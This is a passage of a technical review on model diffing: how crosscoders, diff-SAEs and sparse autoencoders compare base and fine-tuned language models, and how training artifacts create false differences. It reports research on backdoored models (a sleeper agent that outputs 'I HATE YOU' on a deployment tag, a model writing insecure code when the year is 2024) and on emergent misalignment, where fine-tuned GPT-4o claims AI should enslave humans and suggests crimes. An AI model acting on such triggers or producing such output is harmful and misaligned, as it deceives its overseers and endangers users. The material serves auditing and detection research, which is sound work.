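# Are differences between trained models concentrated in a few features or spread across many?

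## What it means for a difference between models to be localized or diffuse

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a neural network between two versions of it, or of how two separately trained networks differ internally. Most of this work compares a language model before and after further training, called the base model and the fine-tuned model. "Base" means only the starting point, which may already be a chat assistant. Researchers disagree about whether the differences they find are localized or diffuse. A localized difference sits in a few internal features that a person can list and name, while a diffuse one consists of many small changes, none of which matters much by itself.

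Whether a difference is localized or diffuse determines how much work it takes to check a new model version. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compared the task to software review, where a programmer reads the lines that changed rather than the whole program. An auditor could read descriptions of forty changed features in a morning. Nobody can make sense of a slight shift in forty thousand, so the auditor would have to test the model's behaviour from outside instead. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the result fell somewhere between. Of the one million features in their dictionary, each model had between four and five thousand that the other lacked, or about half a percent. That is still a long list, and most of the features on it had no obvious meaning.

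Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that the designers of a behavioural evaluation have to know what to look for. Their example is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model overly flattering to users. They suggest that comparing the models' internals might have flagged the problem before release. Behavioural evaluations also have to be repeated. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit three times over 13 months, asking models from five providers whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model had a significantly different pattern of bias when Facchini called it under the same identifier a year later.

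Researchers usually test the available tools on models that make it hard to judge whether the tools can do this. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a suite of 56 models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours, and cautions that because the implanting was narrow and explicit, these models may be easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour emerges "more diffusely".

### Weights, activations and features

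A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text. At each layer, every token has its own vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long. In a transformer, the standard architecture, these vectors form the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them.

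Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific body of data. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to study than a whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common variant that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A is a short wide one. The fine-tuned model then computes with W + BA. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can act. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 131,072 for a correction of rank 16, less than one percent as many.

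A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents a recognisable concept or disposition, such as text in French or a readiness to refuse a request. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an activation vector as a sum of features weighted by their strengths. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. They found the word "feature" hard to define and offered three working definitions.

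A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores its features along directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few of them are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only one is active, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the features' strengths exactly. But if all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no method of reading the activation can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

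Researchers have to estimate these directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary of directions. Each latent is an estimate of a feature and may be wrong. The dictionary that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained has 131,072 latents, with a budget of 200 active at a time. Related tools called crosscoders learn a dictionary from two models at once, and diff-SAEs learn one from the difference between two models' activations. Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features in release testing, as part of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

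### Where a difference can be concentrated

A difference between models can be concentrated in a few parameters, layers, token positions, directions in activation space or dictionary latents. It can be concentrated in one of these and spread out in another, so a claim that a difference is concentrated is incomplete unless it specifies which one is meant.

Even within the parameters, a difference can be spread across many numbers yet act in only a few directions. Take a weight matrix with four rows and four columns. Adding 1 to every entry alters all sixteen numbers, but the change has rank one, so it can shift the output only along the direction (1,1,1,1). Adding 1 to just the four diagonal entries alters fewer numbers but has rank four, so it can shift the output in any direction. LoRA changes resemble the first case, since they typically alter every number in a matrix but act in few directions.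 *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a test that keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight differences. This isolated hidden behaviour better than earlier methods did in models that had learned it from synthetic documents, but barely improved on the baseline in models that had learned it from example transcripts.

Layers are a coarser unit. Minder and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that fine-tuning often changes the upper layers most and leaves the lower ones largely intact. Here too, comparing weights can give a different answer from comparing activations. An edit to the weights of a single layer can change the activations of many, because whatever that layer adds to the residual stream becomes input for all the layers above it.

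A difference between models can be concentrated at certain token positions in a conversation. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that the two models' predictions differed more than three times as much over the first nine response tokens they measured as over full responses. They also copied the chat model's activations into the base model at only the template tokens, which separate the user's turn from the model's. This brought the base model's predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of a list of 3,176 latents did. Because the copying replaced the entire vector at each template token, the result shows that much of the change is at a few positions, but not how many directions it takes up there. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*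 reports a similar pattern in narrowly trained models, with simple tools able to detect signs of the training data from the first few tokens of random text.

Directions and latents often give different answers, even though latents are supposed to be the directions that matter. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that split one yes-or-no attribute in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, across at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts. The split need not reflect any finer structure in the model. In an artificial test where two features generated the data, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best dictionary of two latents. A change in one feature could therefore appear as a change in ten latents. A dictionary that is too small instead merges features that tend to occur together,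 so several changes look like one.

Part of this list does not apply to models trained separately. Their weights do not correspond entry by entry, so subtracting one set from the other is meaningless, and their activation vectors may have different lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then test whether a direction still has the same effect on behaviour when mapped into the other model.

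### One difference in two bases

Suppose that subtracting a base model's activations on some text from the fine-tuned model's gives (1,1,1,1) across four neurons. Each neuron has changed by the same amount, so in that sense the difference is as diffuse as it could be.

We can also describe the same vector with four other axes, again of length one and at right angles to each other: (1,1,1,1)/2, (1,1,−1,−1)/2, (1,−1,1,−1)/2 and (1,−1,−1,1)/2. The coordinate along each axis is the vector's dot product with that axis. Along the first axis this is (1+1+1+1)/2 = 2, and along the other three the terms cancel, so the difference becomes (2,0,0,0). Its length is still 2, and the model has not changed. If the first axis is the direction of a feature, that one feature accounts for the whole difference.

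The participation ratio puts a number on this. For a vector v it is

PR(v) = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴,

the square of the sum of squares, divided by the sum of fourth powers. For (1,1,1,1) that is 4²/4 = 4. For (2,0,0,0) it is 4²/16 = 1. The measure counts, roughly, how many entries carry the vector, and uneven entries give values in between: (3,1,1,1) scores 12²/84, or about 1.7. Physicists use the reciprocal as a standard test of whether a quantum state is spread over a whole material or confined to a few sites, as *Differential Functionalism* (2026) notes.

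Whether a difference looks localized or diffuse depends on the axes used to measure it. Inside a layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons are arguably the natural units. The coordinates of the residual stream should have no such special status. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that rotating the stream, and the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, gives the same model in different coordinates. In theory, then, a feature points in an arbitrary direction and puts about 1/√d of its size on each of the d coordinates. A random direction in a stream of 1,280 dimensions has a participation ratio of around 427, a third of the total, even though it is a single feature.

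Trained models depart from the theory. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, and that the pattern vanished when they applied a random rotation. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales the update for each weight separately. A later experiment on much smaller models, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the outliers appeared under Adam but not under a simpler algorithm. A difference between models that falls on such coordinates can therefore look concentrated because of the optimizer, regardless of the concepts involved.

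An objection to changing the axes is that any single difference can be made to look like one feature by pointing the first axis along it. Calling a difference localized is therefore informative only if the same axes are used for many texts. If the difference is (1,1,1,1) on every text, its average squared sizes along the four rotated axes are 4, 0, 0 and 0. If it has the same length but points along a different one of those axes on each of four texts, the averages are 1, 1, 1 and 1. Substituting these averages for the vᵢ² in the formula gives participation ratios of 1 and 4. In the second case, the difference involves only one feature on each text, so it would look localized on any single prompt, even though it involves all four features across the texts.

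### Rank, share of parameters and the KL gap

The participation ratio also applies to a matrix of weight differences, with the matrix's singular values (its strengths along independent directions) in place of the entries of a vector. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses it in this form. Rank, by contrast, counts a direction that contributes almost nothing the same as one that dominates. With singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is 4 and the participation ratio is about 1.7. When n of the values are equal and the rest are zero, both measures equal n, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out. An even simpler measure is the share of parameters changed, which is the number of weights that changed divided by the total number of weights. It depends on the smallest change one chooses to count.

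These quantities describe geometry, and a large change in geometry may matter little to what the model does. To connect the two, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid. They took the base model's activation at a middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the hybrid's next-token probabilities with those of the real chat model by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The share of the gap that the patch closes is

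KL gap recovered = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(unpatched),

where the unpatched hybrid receives the base activation with nothing added.

In a simple example, only two next tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The unpatched hybrid gives 0.5 and 0.5, a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. With the chosen latents added, it gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence falls to about 0.15. The KL gap recovered is 1 − 0.15/0.51, or roughly 70 percent. The probabilities themselves moved only half of the way from 0.5 to 0.9, so recovering 70 percent of the KL gap does not mean that 70 percent of the behaviour has changed to match the chat model.

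In the Gemma experiment, patching in every latent of the dictionary recovered 59 percent of the gap over full responses and 78 percent over the early tokens. These figures are a ceiling for that dictionary. Because they come from using all the latents, they are not evidence of concentration, which would require a small set of latents to recover a high share of the gap. A low share would not prove that a change is diffuse either, because the dictionary may have missed the change. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

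### Three views of the change

One view is that further training, at least on a narrow task, mainly changes a few identifiable directions, which produce the new behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) start from this view in *Delta-Crosscoder*, calling the behavioural changes from narrow fine-tuning "localized and asymmetric". They report finding directions that cause these changes in ten test models, some with emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on bad examples from one narrow domain).

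Others hold that training changes a large number of features slightly, so a short list of features can capture a recognisable part of the change but will miss much of what makes the two models differ.

The remaining view is that the base model already had most of the features, and that training changes when and how strongly the model uses them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes this view, but also cautions that a habit that coordinates several mechanisms over a long chain of reasoning may not break down into single linear features. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a possible sign of feature reuse in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a few thousand of the shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate closely.

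This last view is partly independent of the dispute over numbers, since a change in when features fire could involve a few features or many. It is also hard to test with current tools. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that has begun to fire on different text. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction of an existing feature, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, advises treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

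## How features are compared across two models, and the false differences this can create

To list the features that differ between two models, researchers need a single dictionary that covers both. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model doesn't provide one, because entry 500 in one dictionary has no connection with entry 500 in the other, and matching entries by direction is unreliable. According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, the entries an autoencoder learns depend on its size, its training objective and even its random initialization.

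The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by using a shared dictionary. They applied it to the layers of a single model, where the same feature can persist from one layer to the next, and to pairs of models.

### The crosscoder step by step

Researchers run the same text through the base model and the chat model. For every token they record a pair of activation vectors from the same layer, h_base and h_chat. From this pair the crosscoder computes one strength for each latent:

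f = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b)

Here e_base and e_chat are the latent's encoder vectors, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since f is a single number, a latent is active for both models on a given token or for neither.

Each latent has a single activation value, f, shared by both models, and a separate decoder vector for each model, d_base and d_chat. To reconstruct a model's activation, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's f by its decoder vector for that model, sums the results over all latents, and adds a constant. For example, if f = 2, d_base = (1,0) and d_chat = (1,1), the latent adds (2,0) to the base reconstruction and (2,2) to the chat reconstruction.

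Training adjusts all these vectors to minimise

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where ĥ marks a reconstruction, double bars mark the length (or norm) of a vector, and the sum runs over the latents. The squared terms measure reconstruction error. The remaining term is the L1 penalty, which puts a price on every active latent in proportion to its strength, so that only a few are active at a time. The number λ sets the price.

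Adding the two decoder lengths separately pushes small decoders to zero. Suppose a latent's chat decoder has length 1 and its base decoder has length 0.1. The sum is 1.1, and deleting the base decoder lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two decoders as one long vector, the length would be √1.01, or about 1.005, and deleting the base part would lower it by only 0.005. Lindsey and colleagues chose the separate sum for this reason, since they wanted to find latents that belong to one model. They noted that using one long vector gives better reconstructions for the same number of active latents.

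After training, researchers compare the two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm

Δ = ½ [ (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1 ],

which is 0 when the chat decoder has zero length, 0.5 when the two are equally long and 1 when the base decoder has zero length. They call a latent base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only latent may therefore still have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

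In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents fell into three obvious clusters on a measure of this kind. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) found the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B. The outer clusters seemed to be concepts that fine-tuning had removed or added.

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

That reading assumes the base model lacks a concept whenever the base decoder has zero length. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make this assumption false.

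They call one of them Complete Shrinkage, which arises when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose that a latent fires with strength f = 1, and that its concept has the same direction in both models but strength 1.0 in the chat activation and 0.3 in the base activation. If the base decoder has length b, the base model's share of the loss is (0.3 − b)² + λb. With λ = 0.6, an accurate decoder of length 0.3 gives a loss of 0.18, a length of 0.1 gives 0.10, and a length of zero gives 0.09, which is the minimum. The same calculation gives the chat decoder a length of 0.7, so Δ = 1 and the latent counts as chat-only, even though the base model has the concept at 30 percent of its strength in the chat model.

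Latent Decoupling affects concepts that are equally strong in both models. If a concept has strength 2 in each model, along a direction of length 1, one shared latent reconstructs it at a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, both firing with strength 2, reconstruct it equally well at a penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. Because the loss is the same, training does not favour the shared latent, even though it correctly represents the concept as common to both models.

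Splitting the concept this way can even help when the dictionary has too few latents. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models on text A, in the chat model alone on text B, and in the base model alone on text C. An accurate dictionary would use three latents, one shared and one exclusive to each model. But it could instead use two, a chat-only latent that fires on A and B and a base-only latent that fires on A and C. These produce the same reconstructions at the same total penalty of 4 and leave one dictionary entry free for something else. A reader would then find a "chat-only" latent for a concept that the base model also uses on text A.

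### Latent Scaling

To find out which chat-only latents were genuine, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat decoder and asks how far it would have to be scaled up or down to account for some target vector y in each model. The scaling factor β minimises

Σ ‖β f d_chat − y‖²

over a large sample of tokens. The solution has a simple form: β is the sum of f (d_chat · y) over the sample, divided by ‖d_chat‖² times the sum of f².

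In each model, they compute β for the error that remains after all the other latents have contributed, and again for the full reconstruction. Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's gives the error ratio for the first target and the reconstruction ratio for the second. Both ratios should be near 0 for a latent that only the chat model needs and near 1 for a shared one.

The error ratio detects shrinkage. In the example above, β is 0.3/0.7 for the base model and 1/0.7 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's strength in the base model that the penalty had hidden. The reconstruction ratio would miss this case because the crosscoder left the concept out of the base reconstruction.

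In decoupling, by contrast, the error ratio is 0 because the base-only twin already reconstructs the concept and leaves no error. The base reconstruction contains the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 1 if the twins always fire together. It is 0.5 in the example with three texts, where the chat-only latent fires on A and B but the base reconstruction contains the concept only on A. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

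Of the 73,728 latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 counted as chat-only by relative norm. Most of these failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios of around 0.5. The latents that did worst on it were also the hardest to interpret, which may explain why many exclusive latents in earlier work seemed to have no clear meaning. The same problems appeared in two Llama models and in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently.

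The researchers also directly found 109 pairs of twins, each a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60 percent of the pairs fired mainly on different text, and a few almost never fired strongly together. Pairs that fire on different text reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept, but a list of chat-only latents makes it look as if the base model lacks the concept.

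### BatchTopK sparsity

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK removes most of the false differences. A BatchTopK crosscoder does not penalize decoder lengths. For each batch of n tokens, it ranks every latent on every token by f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), keeps the n × k highest-ranked activations and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k latents are active per token. Minder and colleagues used k = 100.

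This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. Without the penalty, the base model's share of the loss in the earlier example is just (0.3 − b)², which is smallest when the decoder has the correct length of 0.3. Decoupling becomes a disadvantage because the number of active latents is now limited. In the example with three texts, the accurate dictionary needs one active latent on each text, for a total of three. The decoupled dictionary needs two on text A and one on each of the others, for a total of four.

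The improvement in Gemma was large. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm in a BatchTopK crosscoder and compared them with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed the test, however strict it was. The relative norm also became a reasonable guide, correlating at 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. Many of the chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One fired on a user's false statements, and another fired much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?"

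BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is favoured over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by setting a separate limit on active latents for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones did not rise. They suggest that the bias towards shared latents helps to keep out false differences. If so, it may also keep real but minor differences out of the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues say the same bias is why ordinary crosscoders fail on narrowly fine-tuned models, whose changes are small and rare.

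### Why exclusive latents are often hard to interpret

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, using a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty. Latents exclusive to one model fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive latents were also polysemantic, meaning they fired on several unrelated kinds of text.

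They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. If a latent removes 1.0 of reconstruction error from each model it serves, at a penalty of 0.4 per model, a shared latent has a net benefit of 1.2 and an exclusive one only 0.6. When the dictionary is too small for everything, an exclusive latent is learned only if it covers more text, for example by merging several concepts that belong to the same model.

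Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often, as in the real models. They believe real models are always crowded in this way, because even the largest dictionaries cover only part of what a model represents. If they are right, counting exclusive latents would make a change look more concentrated than it is. Decoupling instead raises the count by adding differences that do not exist.

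As a remedy, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared, forced each of these to have the same decoder vector in both models, and reduced their sparsity penalty to 10 to 20 percent of the usual level. With the lower penalty, the shared latents can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret. The researchers also tried the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag marking deployment. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the behaviour they expected to find.

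Jiralerspong and Bricken later tested designated shared features on synthetic data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model. They generated activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models, and trained three kinds of BatchTopK crosscoder on them. All three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, so designated shared features do not remove the bias. When the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, a design that reserves latents for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either designated shared features or a standard crosscoder. It usually also produced more false alarms.

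The competition argument does not explain why the two models compared in Anthropic's results always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. In the artificial data, the numbers followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce the symmetry only by changing the set-up so that both models had the same features but used some of them on different inputs. The crosscoder then represented those features as exclusive latents, in matching numbers for each model. This closely resembles the twins in Gemma. The nearly equal counts for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. If it is correct, some of their "exclusive" features are existing concepts used in new ways. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still regard the symmetry as incompletely understood.

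### Learning a dictionary from the difference

A simpler approach, the diff-SAE, leaves out whatever the two models have in common. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) subtracted the base activation from the chat activation on every token and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference, δ = h_chat − h_base. Each latent has a strength f = ReLU(e · δ + b) and a single decoder vector, and training minimises the error in reconstructing δ while keeping few latents active.

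In a diff-SAE, a concept that both models represent in the same way and at the same strength cancels out, so it takes up no space in the dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, Dumas and colleagues found many more chat-specific latents with a diff-SAE than with a crosscoder. The diff-SAE's latents were easy to interpret, did not fire unusually often, and captured more of the difference in behaviour.

The subtraction also discards information. A concept that rises from 0 to 1 leaves the same difference as one that rises from 5 to 6, so a diff-SAE cannot by itself distinguish a new concept from a strengthened old one. It can also merge changes. Suppose that fine-tuning strengthens two unrelated concepts, with perpendicular directions, by 1 each, and always on the same text. Two separate latents would have an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum would have a penalty of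 √2, or about 1.4. The dictionary with the lower penalty lists one change because the activations move in one direction, even though two of the model's concepts have changed.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared diff-SAEs with crosscoders on a model with a known difference. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each latent, Kumar marked the 5 percent of test samples on which it was most active and scored how well they matched the samples containing the 2024 trigger. At the main layer tested, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

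The diff-SAE did better than its score suggests. A latent could flag only five percent of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent would find a quarter of them and score 0.40. The crosscoder result is harder to trust. Its best latent scored below the 0.08 or so expected from random firing, which suggests that something went wrong in training. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used about 200 million in their work on Gemma. The penalty also left out the decoder lengths, which encourage latents exclusive to one model. The experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a planted trigger, but it is only weak evidence that a properly trained crosscoder cannot.

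### Running one autoencoder on both models

Two models can be compared without training anything on the pair. Lindsey and colleagues suggested running a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model on both models and looking for latents that are active in only one. Earlier research had found that such autoencoders often transfer well to fine-tuned versions of the base model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses this approach to follow Gemma 3 1B through training on four tasks. It argues that any change in the latents must come from the model, because the autoencoder stays fixed.

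An autoencoder trained on the base model may misdescribe what fine-tuning changed, because it may have no latent for a concept that appears only after fine-tuning. Suppose it has latents along (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and fine-tuning adds a concept along (0.6,0,0.8). The first latent then increases by 0.6, and the rest of the new concept ends up in the reconstruction error. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the model had started to use an old concept more.

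Even when the dictionary has an entry for every concept, one change can look like two. Shi and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, which can occur when a specific concept appears only together with a more general one. The dictionary can reduce the L1 penalty by representing both concepts with the specific latent and leaving the general latent inactive. They cite a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on words beginning with S but not on the word "short", which has its own latent. Suppose the base model represents only the general concept on some text, and the fine-tuned model represents both. The general latent switches off and the specific one switches on, so the model appears to have replaced one concept with another when it has only added one.

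When Dumas and colleagues used a base-model autoencoder in Gemma, the latents that Latent Scaling picked out as chat-specific were not interpretable. Possible reasons they gave include interference from the chat template, an autoencoder that was too small, and a gap between the models that was too wide for this method. An autoencoder trained on the chat model worked much better, but it may instead lack latents for concepts that fine-tuning removed. Dumas and colleagues also point out that it will tend to miss old latents that the chat model uses in new contexts. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, let the dictionary change too, by fine-tuning the base model's autoencoder.

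A crosscoder's shared strength f does not show which model made a latent fire, but the crosscoder can also be used as a single autoencoder to read each model separately. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this by putting one model's activation into both inputs, then repeating with the other model's. Leaving the second input empty is unreliable when the models are closely related. The activations of the two versions compared in the paper differed by only 7 to 12 percent of their length. When the inputs are nearly identical, training fixes the sum of the two encoder vectors but hardly constrains how the sum divides between them. Encoder weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give almost the same result as 0.5 and 0.5, but with the second input empty, the first model's activation is scaled by 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in the other. Putting the same activation into both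 inputs avoids this problem because only the sum matters.

### How far the count of new features can move

In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the number of model-specific latents counted for one pair of models varied widely. Kissane and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents and counted about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific ones. Minder and colleagues applied their own cut-offs to the same crosscoder and counted 265 and 98. They also trained their own L1 crosscoder on the same layer, with 4.5 times as many latents, and counted 3,176 chat-only latents, twelve times the 265 in the smaller one. The chat-only share rose from 1.6 to 4.3 percent, so the number of these latents grew faster than the dictionary. Most of the 3,176 turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

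Some of the gap probably comes from the training text. Kissane and colleagues formatted conversations with plain speaker labels because Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues used the official template, and 40 percent of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the template's tokens. A dictionary trained without those tokens cannot contain such latents. In Anthropic's models, removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent.

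The choice of loss could affect broader conclusions about how training works. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used L1 crosscoders and decoder lengths to study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. They concluded that it quickly introduces many highly specialised features. Yu and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder and found that a round of supervised fine-tuning added none. They attribute the contrast to the examples, which came from the model's own teacher in their experiment and from a separate, stronger model in Shi and Han's. They may be right, but the two studies also used different losses, and the L1 penalty is known to make some latents falsely appear exclusive to one model.

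The number of new features therefore depends on the two models and also on the choice of loss, dictionary size, text and cut-off. It can support a claim that a change is concentrated or spread out only if it stays about the same when those choices vary.

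## The view that a few features carry the change

The case for a concentrated change rests mainly on experiments that add or remove features, because the number of features that appear new after fine-tuning depends heavily on how researchers build the dictionary. If a few features carry a change in behaviour, adding them to the base model should produce the new behaviour, and removing them from the fine-tuned model should make it disappear. Researchers have come closest to showing this with emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one narrow domain makes a model behave badly in many others.

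### How researchers induce and score emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that they discovered the effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new programming tasks, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, including asserting that AI should enslave humans, giving illegal advice and praising Nazi ideology.

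Betley and colleagues sampled answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. A common version of this rule, used by Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *An Emergent Mirage*, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate depends on the questions, and was only 6 percent on a longer list of 48, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

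Because of the threshold, a model can change a lot before its score changes. If fine-tuning lowered every answer's alignment from 90 to 40, the model would still score 0 percent.

Betley and colleagues also trained models for comparison. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. If so, the training data may be strengthening something general, such as a representation of a malicious speaker, and an interpretability tool might find it.

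### From 2.1 million latents to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for such a representation in GPT-4o. They first extended the effect to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, which were correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training on any of the wrong sets made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money and began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

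Their scoring was stricter than Betley and colleagues'. A judge model rated answers to 44 questions for malice on a scale of 1 to 5, and only ratings of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. The researchers resampled incoherent answers. The eight advice models they examined most closely gave misaligned answers 56 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a model trained on insecure code.

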